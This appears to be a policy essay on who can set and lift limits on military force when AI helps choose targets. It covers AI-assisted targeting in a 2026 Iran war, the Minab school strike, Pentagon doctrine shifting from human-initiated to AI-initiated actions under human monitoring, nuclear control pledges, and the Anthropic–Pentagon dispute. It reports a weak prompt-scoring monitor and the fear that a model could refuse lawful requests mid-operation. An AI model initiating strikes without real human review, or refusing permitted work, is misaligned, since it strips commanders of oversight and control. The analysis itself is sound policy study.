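Whether a neighbour should trust a published limit depends largely on who can lift it. In the United States, the president and the defence secretary set most political limits on the armed forces and can lift them. Congress can impose others by withholding money, as it did over Cambodia in 1973. Commanders can usually tighten the rules they receive, but they need approval from above to loosen them.

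Planning staffs have no authority to lift a limit, but they can weaken one by mistake when they enter the limits, maps and target values into the software. A contractor builds the system that runs the checks and shows targets to commanders, and a faulty update could let banned targets through. The company that supplies a language model for that system can train it to refuse certain requests, or sell it only on conditions. President Johnson could settle individual targets over lunch, but American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, too many for a president to review that way, so much of the practical control now lies with people at lower levels.

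### AI in the Iran war

Lyngaas reported for CNN in May 2026, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that American forces had used AI more in Iran than in any earlier conflict. Satellite images, intercepted signals and other data went into programs such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which lists possible targets for commanders to consider. Anthropic's Claude helped flag those targets. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, said the system he had built there could handle over 1,000 targets a day.

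Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary who promised a war without "stupid rules of engagement", told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That may be formally true, but the pace of targeting limits how well anyone can check a target. Ten officers working 12 hours a day to approve 1,000 targets between them would have about seven minutes for each one. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

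### What happened at Minab

The strike on the primary school at Minab on 28 February killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

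Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. The officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to check targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A UN-backed mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack.

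The Pentagon has not published its findings, and in October its leaders planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections at the earliest. Accounts of AI's part in the strike therefore rely on unnamed officials, who describe people trusting software to catch an error. No published evidence shows that software chose the school by itself.

A hard constraint against attacking schools would not have helped, because the database listed the site as a base. The 2019 note could have been an independent second source if the two systems had been connected. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and added AI checks on intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Those checks will help only if they draw on records that the original database lacks.

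### What the rules require

The law of war makes commanders responsible for limiting civilian harm, whatever technology they use, but it does not specify where they may use AI. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Because the directive covers weapons, a program that only recommends targets seems to fall outside its reviews, though Pentagon guidelines from 2020 use similar wording for AI in general.

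In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures American forces use to decide what to fire at. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

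The change from initiating strikes to monitoring them would mean that strikes go ahead, rather than stop, when officers run out of time to examine them. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 strikes in a day and officers can examine only 900. The other 100 do not happen if a person has to initiate each strike, but they go ahead unexamined if people only monitor.

The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise such systems. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law and the rules of engagement. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In June a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days, or until the end of September at the latest, to update its policy on autonomous weapons.

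### Human control of nuclear weapons

Some nuclear-armed states have made firmer promises about nuclear use. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision itself. Russia had made no comparable public pledge.

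The 2022 wording would probably cover an AI planner that ranked nuclear options for a president, since ranking them informs the decision, but the narrower agreement with China might not. Neither clearly covers conventional strikes that could set off a nuclear war, such as one on an early-warning radar. Both are political pledges with no inspection, so a later government could drop them, or keep them in name while officers approved whatever option the software ranked first.

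### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic set limits as a supplier of military AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon had used a special government version of Claude since March 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

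On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain, or might use a law covering goods essential to national security to compel it to supply Claude. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk in early March. American forces still used Claude to support operations in Iran after the talks failed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC.

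The department argues that an elected government decides how to fight within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Its officials fear that a model could refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

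Anthropic says it accepts that the department makes military decisions. It argues that it knows how its models fail, that Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also said the company had never objected to any particular operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports government evidence that Anthropic had said one potential operation would break its terms. That evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement.

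The usage policy could not have caused Claude to refuse a request in battle, though the fear of such a refusal is reasonable. According to the California court, the policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it through the software or see directly how the department used Claude. The government version had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. Refusals come from training or from active safeguards, as when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Any supplier's model might also refuse requests, and deleting a clause from a contract would not prevent that.

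Anthropic's refusal was also a weak restraint on the government. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company set the two restrictions and the government could not lift them, so they were not self-imposed limits like the one at the Yalu. Leaders who want a political limit on their own forces cannot count on a supplier to set it, and if the contract allows all lawful uses, they have to write the limit themselves.

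### Two courts, two answers

The litigation involved two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that one of the two laws covered only sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and that Anthropic was not one. Her ruling permanently blocks that designation but leaves the department free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk notes.

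On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the ruling applies even if Anthropic cannot reach the model after delivery. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

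Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the company's argument that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

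Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the same day that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the department was not using Claude for war activities. He complained that the company forbade battlefield management and weapons development. In the California court's account of the talks, neither is listed among the restrictions Anthropic finally insisted on.

### Changing a limit during a war

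A government at war needs to be able to change a coded limit quickly, but loosening one should require more approval than tightening it. Any commander should be able to tighten a limit immediately for their own forces. Only the official who set the limit, or someone above that official, should be able to loosen it, and a second person should confirm the change, as Arkin's prototype required for changes to its stored law of war. The planner, its contractor and the model's developer should have no power to loosen it. Washington took only hours to lift the five-mile ban at the Yalu in 1950, so approval by senior officials need not be slow. Aircrews under attack cannot wait even that long, so the planner's limits should not restrict their right to defend themselves.

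Each change to the limits needs a record of its exact wording, who approved it, when and why, and when it expires. Emergency permissions should expire soonest. Nixon's instruction to "do it, but don't say it" left General Lavelle without such a record, and people were still arguing about his authority half a century later. A government can keep the record secret during the war and still show it to the officers who must obey it and to a few members of Congress.

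Suppose a president widens a no-strike zone along a border from 10 to 15 miles because the neighbour is threatening to join the war. If the order takes three hours to reach every unit, American forces carrying out 1,000 strikes a day will carry out about 125 in that time. If 4 per cent of those fall in the new strip, five strikes will break a promise the president has just made. A program that checks every strike against the current limit just before launch could reduce the delay to minutes.

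If a new limit is set when a plan is already under way, the planner should rebuild the whole plan rather than only remove banned targets. A raid well outside the new zone may depend on a raid inside it to destroy a radar that threatens its aircraft. Approved missions that have not left should wait until staff have checked them again, and commanders should recall or divert aircraft already on their way. Some missiles cannot be recalled, so the government may have to warn the neighbour that a last strike is coming.

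When leaders loosen a limit, the software should not automatically revive plans it had rejected. A month-old plan may be based on month-old images, so staff should check its targets as if they were new.

### In the model, in software or in orders

A government can put a limit in several places, and the choice affects who controls it.

| Where the limit is | Who can change it | Likely time | Main weakness |
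|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The developer, or a government able to retrain the model | Weeks, including new tests | The model may miss cases or refuse permitted work |
| A separate checking program | Officials whom the government names | Minutes to hours | It catches only what its designers coded, in plans that pass through it |
| Orders | Political leaders and commanders | Minutes to hours | People can misread or stretch them |
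| A supplier's contract | Both parties | Weeks or months | The supplier may be unable to detect a breach |

Political limits belong in orders, and a separate program should enforce them. The order establishes the limit's authority and purpose, and the program checks every plan against it faster than any staff could. Staff should also put the limit in the model's instructions so that the model generates plans that are more likely to pass.

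Training is a poor way to impose a limit that leaders may need to lift within a week. Replacing the model would also take too long, since the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. Training is better suited to lasting prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, where it can back up the separate program. But the appeals court's ruling gives suppliers a reason not to train even these prohibitions into a model, because a restriction that a company adds on its own initiative may count against the company. A government that wants its planner to refuse attacks on hospitals should require the refusal in the contract and test for it before accepting the model.
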